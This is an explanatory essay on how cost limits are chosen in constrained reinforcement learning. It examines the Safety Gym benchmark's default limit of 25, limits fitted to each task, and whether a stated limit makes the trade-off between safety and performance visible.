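# Who sets the cost limit: how thresholds are chosen in constrained optimisation, and whether a stated limit makes the trade-off visible

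## What a cost limit is, and why a stated limit is called transparent

Constrained optimisation means finding the best option among those that respect every stated limit. For example, a firm might seek the highest profit it can make from a fixed stock of raw materials. Machine-learning engineers use the same idea to control side effects, training a system to do its task as well as possible while keeping some measured harm, such as collisions, harmful answers or loss of privacy, at or below a number that somebody has chosen. The common alternative is to subtract a fixed number of points from the system's score for each unit of harm and train it to maximise the result.

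Advocates of a stated limit consider it more transparent because an outsider can compare it with the measured harm and object that it is too high. Critics answer that a person still has to pick the number, often after seeing how much each candidate limit would reduce task performance, and that picking it therefore still means trading harm against performance.

### The constrained problem

Much of the work on such limits is in reinforcement learning, the training of a system by trial and error. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward over one episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish.

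Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard extension. The designer defines a cost, a second number that records harm or risk and stays separate from the reward. The designer also fixes a cost limit, written d, which is the largest expected cost a policy may incur. (Papers also call d a threshold, a budget or a constraint level.) A policy within the limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the problem in its current notation:

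maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) its expected return and J_C(π) its expected total cost, usually with later steps counting slightly less than earlier ones. The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half meets a limit of 25. Designers who care about the bad episodes can instead use a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a bad outcome at, say, 5 per cent.

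The penalty approach has no cost limit d. Instead, the designer fixes a penalty weight w before training, and the system maximises J(π) − w × J_C(π). The weight is the amount of return that one unit of cost is worth. The designer does not set the policy's cost directly, because it results from the maximisation.

In practice the two approaches look alike from inside the training run. Many constrained methods rewrite the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which plays the part of the penalty weight but moves during training:

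max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current λ and adjusting λ. It raises λ if the measured cost exceeds d and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is below d. λ is still a weight on the cost, as in the penalty approach, but the algorithm finds it using the limit d that the designer supplies. Under the penalty approach, the designer chooses the weight and learns the resulting cost afterwards.

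### A toy trade-off curve

Suppose that a warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers and incurs one unit of cost each time it touches a shelf. Each episode is one shift. Its engineers have trained it under many limits and found that the best return at limit d is 10√d. This function is the trade-off curve. Its slope at the limit, 5/√d, is the shadow price, the return gained by allowing one more unit of cost.

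| Cost limit (contacts per shift) | Best return (parcels per shift) | Shadow price (parcels per extra contact) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 49 | 70 | 0.71 |

At a limit of 25, the robot delivers 50 parcels, and one more permitted contact would add about one parcel. At a limit of 36, it delivers 60, and one more contact would add 0.83 of a parcel. The penalty approach gives the same policies if the weight equals the shadow price. With a weight of 1, the robot maximises 10√d − d, which peaks at d = 25, so setting the weight to 1 produces the same policy as setting the limit to 25.

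Now suppose the warehouse manager needs 60 parcels a shift. The engineers start at a limit of 25, see a return of 50, and raise the limit until the return reaches 60, at a limit of 36. They could instead have minimised the number of contacts subject to a return of at least 60. The minimum is also 36, since (60/10)² = 36, and the policy is the same. No policy delivers 60 parcels with fewer contacts, because the best return at any limit below 36 is below 60. In both procedures the manager fixed the return and the cost limit followed from it, though the safety documentation can still truthfully state "cost limit: 36".

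Mirror problems of this sort also appear in real training methods. Roy and colleagues found that when a system has many limits, learning on the main task can stall while the algorithm searches for a policy that meets them all. They addressed this by making success at the task another constraint, treated the same way as the behavioural ones.

An outsider can tell which quantity the engineers held fixed by seeing how the results change when the robot changes, but not from a single published number. For example, we can compare three teams that all started at 36 contacts and 60 parcels, after better hardware raises the trade-off curve from 10√d to 12√d.

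| What the team holds fixed | Contacts with the new robot | Parcels with the new robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit of 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Return of at least 60 | 25 | 60 |
| Penalty weight of 0.83 | 52 | 86 |

The team with a true cost limit uses the whole improvement to handle more parcels. The team with a return floor uses it to improve safety, and its "limit" falls to 25. Under the fixed weight, contacts rise by 44 per cent although nobody has changed a setting. That last row is a good argument for limits, even though the limit and the weight initially described the same policy. The table also gives a practical test, because how a limit moves when the system improves is evidence of what its owners were protecting.

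### The case for stating the limit

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, made the argument from experience with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They wanted classifiers to meet several goals at once, such as keeping the rate of positive decisions for men within ten per cent of the rate for women. With penalties, a practitioner has to find a weight for each goal, and changing one weight affects the other goals too. A constraint, they write, has "absolute meaning". In their example, a requirement of 80 per cent recall in India (recall is the share of true cases that the classifier catches) means the same thing whether it stands alone or beside a hundred similar requirements for other countries. It is also easier to verify, since anyone with the test data can measure recall and compare it with 80 per cent.

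Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to choose penalty weights when an agent has several requirements to meet. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, keeping off lava 99 per cent of the time and avoiding an empty battery 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, in every combination. With the marker requirement alone, all seven weights satisfied it and several still allowed good performance on the task. With two requirements, 2 of 49 combinations gave a policy that met both and did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 did. A finer grid might have found one that worked, but the search would have taken more training runs. As an alternative, they restrict the cost to a yes-or-no event at each step. The limit is then a percentage of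 the time, which a game designer can write down without training anything first. Roy and colleagues credit the general idea, that constraints make a task easier for its end user to specify, to Ray and others, who built the Safety Gym benchmark.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the fullest statement in *Position*, which they have since revised. They urge deep-learning researchers to stop using fixed penalties wherever a problem has explicit targets. They point out that a constraint level has the same unit as the thing it limits, while a penalty weight has no intuitive meaning and rarely carries over from one model or dataset to another. Their example is a small image classifier in which at most half the connections were to remain active. Five rounds of search, each a full training run, led to a penalty weight of 0.221, and nobody outside the project could tell from that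 number that the limit was half the connections.

They argue from this that a stated limit makes developers easier to hold accountable, because others can check, report and contest it. If a developer relaxes the limit, the change is visible in the published number. Lowering a penalty weight makes the same concession but looks like routine tuning. This is the strongest form of the transparency claim, and it holds even if the limit is set at the wrong level, as long as the limit is public and somebody measures against it.

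Ramirez and colleagues also use a worked example to prove that in some problems no weight gives the same solution as the limit. The aim is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x at most ε. The objective falls as x grows and the constrained quantity rises, so the best choice is the largest x the limit allows. With ε = 0.6, this gives sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. If a fixed weight c replaces the limit, the aim becomes to minimise cos x + c sin x. That sum is concave in x, so its minimum always lies at one end of the range. Any weight below 1, including the correct multiplier, 0.75, leads to x = π/2, where the constrained quantity is 1 and breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, where the constrained quantity is 0 and the objective is at its worst.

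For reinforcement learning, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best return is a concave function of the limit, provided some policy meets the limits with room to spare. The toy curve above has this shape. Intuitively, this holds because policies can be random. If a coin toss before each episode decides between a policy of cost 16 and return 40 and a policy of cost 36 and return 60, the average cost is 26 and the average return is 50. The trade-off curve therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, and every point on such a curve has a supporting weight. Randomising also resolves the cosine example. Picking x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise keeps the average of the constrained quantity at 0.6 and lowers the average objective to 0.4, half of what the best single x achieves. Cotter and colleagues use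 randomisation too. Their algorithm returns a random mixture of models, with at most one more model than there are constraints.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore treats the constrained problem as no harder than the unconstrained one, apart from finding the right multipliers. The theorem does not carry over fully to practice, because a neural network of a given size can represent only some policies, and where the curve has a straight stretch, a single weight fits a whole range of costs. Still, the argument that weights cannot reach the desired policy is weaker for reinforcement learning than for deep learning in general, so the remaining case for limits there is mostly that people can understand them.

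Ramirez and colleagues also give evidence on ease of use. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half in each class, and required that the average predicted probability of one class be at least 70 per cent. For the Lagrangian method they varied the dual step-size, which sets how much the multiplier grows when the constraint is violated. Of the 20 step-sizes they tried, 15, ranging from about 0.002 to 100, brought the classifier to 70 per cent. One of the other five was zero, which switches the method off, and four were too small for the multiplier to grow in time. When they used the same 20 numbers as penalty weights, none gave 70 per cent. A weight of 1 gave 54 per cent, and the next weight up, 2.15, gave 75 per cent with lower accuracy than the constrained solution.

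In the successful constrained runs, the multiplier settled near 1.83, a value between those two weights that the sweep did not include. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a finer sweep might find a weight that works. The experiment is good evidence that limits save labour, but it does not show whether a suitable weight exists.

### Where the level comes from

All of these arguments assume that somebody has already chosen the level. Cotter and colleagues describe a practitioner who already has a goal and wants to express it. Ramirez and colleagues restrict their recommendation to problems with explicit targets, which is fair but leaves out where the targets come from. Their revised paper answers five counterarguments, none of which addresses where a threshold comes from when there is one. The first comes closest, by allowing that some quantities have no clear threshold.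 An earlier version included a paragraph on choosing levels, which said that domain knowledge often informs them, that a level set too tightly may make the problem impossible, and that one set too loosely may achieve little. That paragraph treats the choice as a technical difficulty and doesn't discuss who makes it.

Their own experiments show how much this leaves open. In the 70 per cent task, the classes were evenly balanced, so nothing in the data favoured 70 over 60 or 80, and meeting the target lowered accuracy on the training data from 99.75 to 84.25 per cent. In the image-classifier task, accuracy on the training data stayed above 99.9 per cent at every weight they tried, including the one that left only a quarter of the connections active. The limit was 50 per cent, though a limit of 25 would have barely reduced that accuracy. Unexplained limits are harmless in demonstrations of an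 algorithm, but if the limit were on injuries instead of connections, a critic would first ask why that number was chosen.

Privacy researchers met the problem earlier. Differential privacy is a method of adding noise to published statistics, and its parameter ε caps how much a release can reveal about any one person. A larger ε means more accurate figures and weaker protection. *Differential Privacy* (2014) says that most earlier work studied "how the knob works rather than how it should be set". Every experiment had a stated, checkable limit, but experimenters picked values from 0.01 to 7 "with little justification". Because ε enters as an exponent, a value of 0.1 lets the probability of a bad event rise by about 10 per cent, while a value of 7 lets it rise by a factor of about 1,100.

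*On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) relays an account of how one group chose its ε. A practitioner graphed accuracy against privacy loss. The group picked a value that gave sufficient accuracy, then tripled it so that researchers could make further releases without going back to a committee for more. In the terms of the toy example, the group set a floor on the return, read off the cost limit and added a margin for convenience. The published number was precise and anyone could have contested it, but a reader who saw only the number would have taken it for a judgement about privacy. The paper criticises formal descriptions of such limits for omitting that they are "a question of social choice".

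Researchers in reinforcement learning do the same, to a lesser degree. Roy and colleagues admit that designers find it hard to set thresholds by intuition. They cite earlier robot-simulation experiments in which Zhang and others trained an unconstrained policy, one that ignores cost, to learn the typical range of costs before choosing limits. Roy and colleagues propose expressing the limit as a percentage of the time, which removes the need for that trial run. People can understand such a limit, but expressing it this way gives no reason to choose 99 per cent over 95.

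Analysts also use constraints when they intend to choose the limit after seeing the results. Ramirez and colleagues note that constrained methods suit problems with several objectives and no fixed targets. The analyst solves the problem at a series of limits, traces the trade-off curve and then selects a point on it. This is sensible, but the limit at that point records a preference between harm and performance, just as a penalty weight does. Once written down, it looks the same as a limit set beforehand on grounds of harm alone.

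Whether a stated limit makes the trade-off visible therefore depends on facts that the number itself does not contain. For any given limit, five questions bring them out:

- Who chose it? A regulator, a company and a graduate student with a benchmark to finish answer to different people.
- In what unit? Shelf contacts or a percentage of the time mean something to an outsider, and a score from another model may not.
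- Before or after seeing performance? If the choice came after, the limit may be a return floor in disguise.
- For what published reason? A reason that refers to harm is open to challenge on the evidence about harm. "Sufficient accuracy" is a reason too, of another kind, and readers need to know which they have.
- How did its owners later revise it? They may tighten it as the system improves, leave it alone, or loosen it when performance disappoints, and some methods allow the last only at a stated cost.

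## The limit of 25 in the Safety Gym benchmark

Researchers who test constrained reinforcement learning on simulated robots often set the cost limit at 25. The number comes from the first experiments on Safety Gym, a set of test environments that OpenAI released in November 2019. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) described the environments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They covered the limit in one sentence and argued over several pages that constraints should become the standard way to state safety requirements.

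### Robots, tasks and costs

In each environment a simulated robot moves around a cluttered floor. Point turns and moves in a plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls per leg. The task is to reach a series of positions (Goal), press a series of highlighted buttons (Button) or push a box to a series of positions (Push). The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 environments with safety requirements. Nine more contain nothing unsafe and are for debugging. The software rearranges the layout before every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

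The unsafe elements are forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and wrong buttons. In the experiments, a step with any unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost and every other step adds 0. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its cost lies between 0 and 1,000. Because the cost counts steps rather than incidents, a robot that stands in a forbidden area for 25 steps incurs the same cost as one that touches a vase 25 separate times, for one step each. A robot that hits two things in the same step incurs a cost of 1 for that step.

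### The argument for constraints

Ray and colleagues start from engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm. They argue that a penalty weight is a poor tool for this because designers have no "invertible map" they could use before training to find the right weight for a desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A fixed weight also doesn't keep the robot safe during training, which matters if it learns in the real world.

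OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, the post that launched the benchmark, explains that designers who use constraints "pick outcomes" and let the algorithm work out the trade-offs. In the post's example, which VentureBeat (2019) quotes, the designer of a self-driving car picks an acceptable collision rate before training begins.

Ray and colleagues also explain why they prefer a limit to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which scores performance and safety separately, with no threshold for either. They write that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system "meaningfully or usefully safer". The cost limit marks that point. If they are right, choosing a limit need not involve a trade-off. The designer would find the saturation point from facts about harm, and the shadow price would be irrelevant, because going below the limit would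 bring no benefit and no gain in performance would justify going above it.

They then discuss a critique from research on alignment, the problem of getting a system to behave as its user intends. The critique is that a designer can specify a cost function as badly as a reward function, so constraints might only move the problem from one to the other. A critic in VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* gives the example of a car that is told to avoid collisions but could still drive two centimetres from other cars.

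Ray and colleagues answer that the usual remedy, learning what people want from human data, can also be used with constraints, because the same methods can learn cost functions. They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a robot that assembles widgets would need a new reward to build a different product, but it could keep the same rule against striking a human.

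This is a reasonable answer about cost functions, though they ran no experiment to test the conjecture. It doesn't address the limit, because even a perfectly learned cost function that could detect every blow to a human would not determine how many blows per episode are acceptable.

### How the paper sets the number

Ray and colleagues define the cost limit as "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that a person fixes and the training does not learn. The Safety Gym environments report costs but contain no limit, because Ray and colleagues regard that choice as belonging to the system's human designer. To run experiments, however, they had to make that choice themselves. They set d = 25 in all constrained cases and give no reason.

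The Safety Gym paper converts its cost limit of 25 over 1,000 steps into a cost rate of 0.025, which means that a robot exactly at the limit does something unsafe in one step out of 40. The same limit applies to all three robots, all three tasks and both levels of clutter.

The paper does not report whether the researchers chose 25 before or after seeing training results. They tuned other settings by hand for each class of algorithm "to attain reasonable performance", but used the same limit for every algorithm. They may have first looked at the costs of robots trained without a limit, since a limit above those costs would not have constrained the robots.

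### What the limit cost in return

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that ignore cost. Their Lagrangian versions adjust a multiplier during training to keep the cost near the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty at each update. The table gives each algorithm's results at the end of training, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.0. The middle column measures cost above the limit, so a score of 0 means the robots met the limit.

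| Algorithm | Return, all 18 environments | Cost above the limit, all 18 environments | Return, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the return. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35.4% of it in the less cluttered environments and 12.6% in the more cluttered ones. With the Doggo robot it kept none, although Doggo walked well when training ignored cost. CPO kept about half of Doggo's return but exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

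These results are evidence against the claim that people always tune limits to protect return. Ray and colleagues kept the limit at 25, published Doggo's failure and concluded that the field needed better algorithms. They could have raised the limit until Doggo did something useful, as the warehouse engineers raised theirs to reach 60 parcels.

However, nobody depended on Doggo for practical work. A benchmark that current algorithms fail is useful to its builders because it leaves room to measure progress, and Ray and colleagues wanted their environments to range from easy to hard. A company would have a much stronger motive to raise its chosen limit if its product stopped working at that limit.

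Later results suggest that they were right not to. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the benchmark in *Safety-Gymnasium* and tested 16 algorithms. On Doggo's less cluttered Push task, TRPO-Lagrangian now kept 53 per cent of unconstrained PPO's return while using 78 per cent of the permitted cost. On the corresponding Goal task, CPO kept 30 per cent of the return and used half the permitted cost. On Button, there was still no algorithm that met the limit and kept more than 2 per cent of the return.

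The comparison with 2019 is rough, because the newer benchmark runs on different software and each team measured return against its own version of PPO. Still, part of the loss in 2019 probably came from the algorithms and their code. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) similarly say in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that earlier software, including the CPO code used with Safety Gym, led many papers to report worse results than the methods could achieve.

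Engineers who choose a limit after looking at performance see only the returns that their current algorithms reach at each limit, not the true trade-off curve. Raising the limit in 2019 to get the Doggo robot moving would have allowed more unsafe steps to make up for weak algorithms.

### Whether saturation supports 25

Safety Gym adds 1 to the cost for every unsafe step, whether it is the tenth in an episode or the fortieth. The saturation argument therefore doesn't justify 25 in particular, because that would require unsafe steps to stop mattering once an episode had no more than 25 of them.

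Saturation points exist where harm depends on crossing a physical threshold. If a battery is safe below a certain temperature, cooling it further achieves little. Safety Gym has no such threshold. Its forbidden areas are circles on the floor with no physical effect, and Ray and colleagues describe the elements as inspired by practical safety problems but not exact simulations of them. There are no facts about injuries or breakages from which to derive a limit of 25 rather than 10 or 60.

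The scoring method in "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also fits badly with a limit that gives no credit for reducing cost below 25. To judge safety during training, the paper counts all cost, including cost below the limit, on the ground that equal sums of cost typically mean equal safety risk. If two robots both meet the limit and earn the same return, the paper ranks the one with the lower cost rate over training as better. By this reasoning, cutting the cost from 25 to 5 removes as much risk as cutting it from 45 to 25.

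The cost rate and the saturation point don't formally contradict each other if the first applies to the training period and the second to the finished policy. But this distinction doesn't explain why contact with a vase should carry risk during training and none afterwards.

If the obstacles stood for people, the obvious saturation point would be zero. Ray and colleagues write in their abstract that robots should never injure humans while exploring, and a rule against striking people does not normally have a limit of 25. A positive limit has a practical justification because, as they point out, standard algorithms must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. But this justification depends on what algorithms can achieve, so it brings performance back into the choice of the limit. The saturation argument is a good reason to use limits for hazards with a known safe level, but it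 does not support the limit of 25.

### How 25 became a default

Ji and colleagues evaluated their algorithms with the limit at 25 and gave no reason for it in the main text of their paper. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of a software library from an overlapping group of researchers, also reports all its safe-learning results at 25 without explaining the number. The reason is probably that a new algorithm is easier to compare with an old one if both face the same limit, which is sensible for a benchmark but has nothing to do with harm.

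The limit stayed at 25 when new tasks were added, but it was much stricter on some tasks than on others. In Ji and colleagues' results, unconstrained PPO incurred 1.31 times the permitted cost on Doggo's Push task, or about 33 unsafe steps, so meeting the limit required a cut of about a quarter. On a new task in which a simulated humanoid runs under a speed restriction, unconstrained PPO incurred 38.42 times the permitted cost, or about 960, which required a cut of 97 per cent. The limit also allows a larger proportion of unsafe steps in shorter episodes. Liu and colleagues list the Circle tasks, which were also added, at 500 steps per episode, so a cost of 25 is 5 per cent of steps, compared with 2.5 per cent in a 1,000-step episode.

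The loss of return also varied widely. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98 per cent across the speed-restricted tasks and lost 45 per cent of the return. In OmniSafe's results for Car on the less cluttered Button task, unconstrained PPO had a return of 17.5 at a cost of 374, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.3 and still averaged a cost of 55.5, more than twice the limit. An engineer who needed the buttons pressed would have questioned the limit at that point, but a researcher comparing algorithms had no need to.

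OmniSafe's results also show that the limit can directly determine how much unsafe behaviour occurs. One family of methods handles the limit by ending episodes early. On several Button and Goal tasks, these methods recorded an average cost of exactly 25.00, the full limit, with no variation between runs. A limit of 15 would presumably have produced an average cost of 15.

Liu and colleagues test each algorithm at three limits instead of using 25, and average the scores. Their benchmark, DSRL, is for offline learning, in which an algorithm learns only from recorded episodes. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for tasks from two other simulators. They explain that they use several limits because earlier studies tested only one, and an algorithm ought to cope with safety requirements of different strictness. They don't explain why they chose these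 values, and how strict each one is again depends on the length of the episode. In a Safety-Gymnasium episode of 1,000 steps, the limits allow a cost of 2 to 8 per cent of the number of steps. In one of the other simulators, a ball-rolling task lasts only 100 steps, and the limits allow 10 to 40 per cent.

A limit of 25 was still common in 2026. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the "native cost limit" of Safety Gymnasium, as if it were a property of the environments, although Ray and colleagues had deliberately left the limit out of the original ones. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) applies 25 to ten tasks, except for one older method whose design requires a cost of zero. *SGPC* (2026) describes 25 as the default for all its environments and also tests stricter limits of 15 and 5. These additional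 tests suggest that a limit of 25 leaves room for greater safety.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) keeps the limit of 25 but applies it to a different statistic. The original limit applies to the average cost over all episodes. This paper counts a method as safe only if the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is at most 25 in every training run. PPO-Lagrangian failed this much stricter standard in at least one run on each of the four running tasks. Two papers can therefore state the same limit but require quite different behaviour, so readers need to know which statistic it applies to.

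Other recent work treats the limit as adjustable. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, lets users tighten or loosen the limit to change how hard the task is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) sets limits task by task for a similar reason. Both state that the limit in a benchmark is there to make the test informative. A limit chosen for that purpose does not reflect a judgement about acceptable harm, so an engineer who copied it into a real robot would be using a number meant to set the difficulty of a test.

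*OmniPiano* (2026), in which simulated robot hands play the piano, reports results at cost limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. The cost in this test comes from the power the hands' actuators use. With CPO, the two stricter limits gave lower reward and less accurate playing than the two looser ones, as expected from a trade-off curve. But with a second algorithm, CUP, the loosest limit gave the least accurate playing.

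Loosening a limit cannot lower the best attainable return, because every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one. The CUP result therefore probably reflects the training method, or chance, since there were only three runs at each limit. Publishing results at several limits gives readers much more to judge by than results at a single inherited limit. But someone who chose a limit from the CUP results alone could mistake a training failure for a real trade-off between safety and return.

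## Limits fitted to the difficulty of each task

A uniform limit of 25 is much harder for a robot to meet on some tasks than on others, so some researchers give each task its own limit. Li, Ruan and Geng do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). The paper is mainly about learning a constraint from judgements of a robot's behaviour. To test whether their method learned the right constraint, they needed true limits to compare it with, and they had to choose those limits themselves.

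The experiments use six tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In the three locomotion tasks, simulated bodies called HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid run forward as fast as they can, and each time step above a set speed adds 1 to the cost. In the three navigation tasks (Goal, Push and Button), each collision of the Point robot adds 1. The cost limit is 5 for every locomotion task, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button.

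Li and colleagues explain that the limits "scale with difficulty", which keeps the evaluation informative. They rank Goal as the easiest navigation task because the robot only has to reach a place while avoiding stationary obstacles. Push adds a box to move, and Button adds obstacles that move by themselves.

They call this scaling a standard protocol and cite *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024). That paper also varies the cost limit in some of its experiments, to show that its method adapts to different conditions. But the field has more than one convention, since Ji and colleagues and OmniSafe both used a limit of 25 for every task.

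### The test with a uniform limit of 20

Li and colleagues checked their reasoning by running all six tasks again with a limit of 20. The table shows the results for PPO-Lagrangian, which trains on the true costs. The other three methods learn the cost from simulated judgements, so their results reflect both the limit and errors in the learned cost.

| Task | Fitted limit | Return at fitted limit | Return at limit of 20 | Change |
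|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | +7% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | +1% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | +6% |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 | none |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | −62% |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | −71% |

PPO-Lagrangian kept 38 per cent of its return on Push and 29 per cent on Button. These losses are large, but smaller than Li and colleagues suggest when they describe the results on both tasks as a "performance collapse", with returns near zero.

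They also write that tight limits make complex tasks "infeasible". But PPO-Lagrangian met the limit of 20 on both tasks, with an average cost of 19.82 on Push and 18.50 on Button, so feasible policies existed. It lost return by meeting the limit, and the word "infeasible" makes this ordinary trade-off sound like an impossibility.

They also worry that loose limits make simple tasks "vacuous". At a limit of 20, however, the three running robots had average costs between 19.5 and 20.8, so the limit still constrained them. Loosening it from 5 to 20 roughly quadrupled the time they spent speeding and gained them little return. Walker2d gained 18 points, far less than the variation of 142 points between runs at the original limit. This is a good argument for keeping the limit at 5 on these tasks, since it adds safety with almost no loss of return.

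Li and colleagues report no variation between runs at the uniform limit, so readers can't tell how stable those results are. They also tried only one uniform value, 20. A uniform limit of 40 would presumably have preserved the returns on Push and Button while letting the other robots take more risk. The results therefore show that a limit of 20 sharply reduces returns on two of the tasks, but not that uniform limits fail in general.

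### Why the harder tasks get the looser limits

Dividing the change in return by the change in the limit gives a rough average of the shadow price between the two limits. Return is on different scales across the six tasks, so a fair comparison uses percentages of the return at the fitted limit. Each extra permitted collision added about 4 per cent on Push and 3.5 per cent on Button. Each extra permitted step of speeding added about 0.5 per cent on HalfCheetah and less on the other two running tasks.

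The limits are therefore looser on tasks where safety requires giving up more return. A penalty weight has a similar effect, since a robot trained with one incurs cost wherever doing so earns enough return. Here the researchers made the adjustment by hand, and the paper lists the resulting limits.

Goal and Button are the clearest example because they use the same robot and measure cost in the same unit. The limit is 20 collisions per 1,000-step episode on Goal and 40 on Button, yet nothing in the paper suggests that a collision does less harm on Button. The limit is twice as high there because the task is harder and the robot would otherwise achieve much less.

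One defence of fitting limits to each task's difficulty is that some contact may be unavoidable in a room full of moving obstacles, so a fair limit has to allow for it. That would be a good reason if the contact were unavoidable, but PPO-Lagrangian averaged fewer than 20 collisions on Button when the limit required it to.

The other defence, from economics, is that someone who can tolerate a fixed total of harm across several activities should allow more of it where it achieves the most. This is sound in principle, but it needs a common measure of what the activities achieve, and there is no way to convert a point of return on Button into points on Humanoid. It also needs somebody to have fixed the total, which nobody did here.

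Li and colleagues do not say whether they chose the limits of 35 and 40 before or after seeing returns. The order matters less than usual here because the reason they give for these limits is about performance.

### Half the speed of an unconstrained robot

Another approach is to base each limit on how the robot behaves without one. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) tested their new training algorithm, FOCOPS, on six simulated walking and swimming robots. The cost at each step was the robot's speed. They first trained each robot with ordinary PPO, ignoring cost, for a million samples, and then set the limit at 50 per cent of the speed it had reached. The limits ranged from 20.14 for Humanoid to 151.99 for HalfCheetah.

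This procedure has advantages over choosing a number for each task by hand. Anyone with the software can repeat the calculation, and the researchers cannot quietly favour one task. Every robot also has to make the same proportional cut, which the uniform limit of 25 did not require.

But Zhang and colleagues give no reason for choosing half. In an appendix, they also train FOCOPS with limits of 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the unconstrained cost, to confirm that it works under both strict and loose limits. They treat these limits as test conditions and do not argue that a robot at half speed is safe or that one at three-quarters speed is dangerous. For a second set of tasks, in which robots circle a track and incur cost for leaving a safe zone, they simply set the limit at 50.

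Before setting the speed limits, they looked at how fast each robot went without one, which is only one point on the trade-off curve. They didn't need to know how much return the robot would lose at each candidate limit. Their limits therefore depended less on performance than the one in the toy example, which the warehouse engineers raised until the robot delivered 60 parcels.

The dependence still matters because the limit is set relative to a machine that nobody has tried to make safe. Suppose the warehouse robot touches a shelf 72 times a shift when it ignores contacts. Under the 50 per cent rule, its limit is 36. If the company then fits faster motors and the unconstrained robot touches a shelf 100 times a shift, the limit rises to 50, even though the shelves are no sturdier and the published rule hasn't changed. More training could also raise the limit, since a robot trained for ten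 million samples would probably run faster than one trained for a million.

Zhang and colleagues repeat the common argument that designers struggle to judge how large a penalty should be. But they avoided the equally difficult judgement of how fast is too fast by setting their speed limits at a fraction of whatever speed the robot happened to move at.

### A limit that came before the data

In offline learning, where the algorithm learns only from recorded data, the natural reference point for a limit is the cost of the policy that produced the data. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) instead fixed the limit first and then built the data-producing policies around it. It generated 10,000 small random decision problems, all with an average cost limit of 0.1. Some of the policies had a cost of 0.09, just within the limit, and others had a cost of 0.11, just over it.

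Fixing the limit first made the test more demanding. Offline methods usually stay close to the behaviour in their data, because they have little evidence about anything else. When the data came from the policy with a cost of 0.11, the methods that stayed close to that policy broke the limit, and only the full version of COptiDICE generally met it. If Lee and colleagues had set the limit at the cost of the data, an algorithm that copied the data perfectly would have passed, and the test would not have shown whether it could behave more safely than the policy that produced the data.

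The same problem would arise outside a benchmark. A company that bases a limit on records of its current operation makes its existing habits, including bad ones, the standard.

Lee and colleagues give no reason for setting the limit at 0.1. They designed the random problems so that one action in every state has no cost, which guarantees that some policy would meet even a limit of zero. As far as the paper shows, they did not base 0.1 on performance. They could not have based it on harm either, because randomly generated problems involve no harm.

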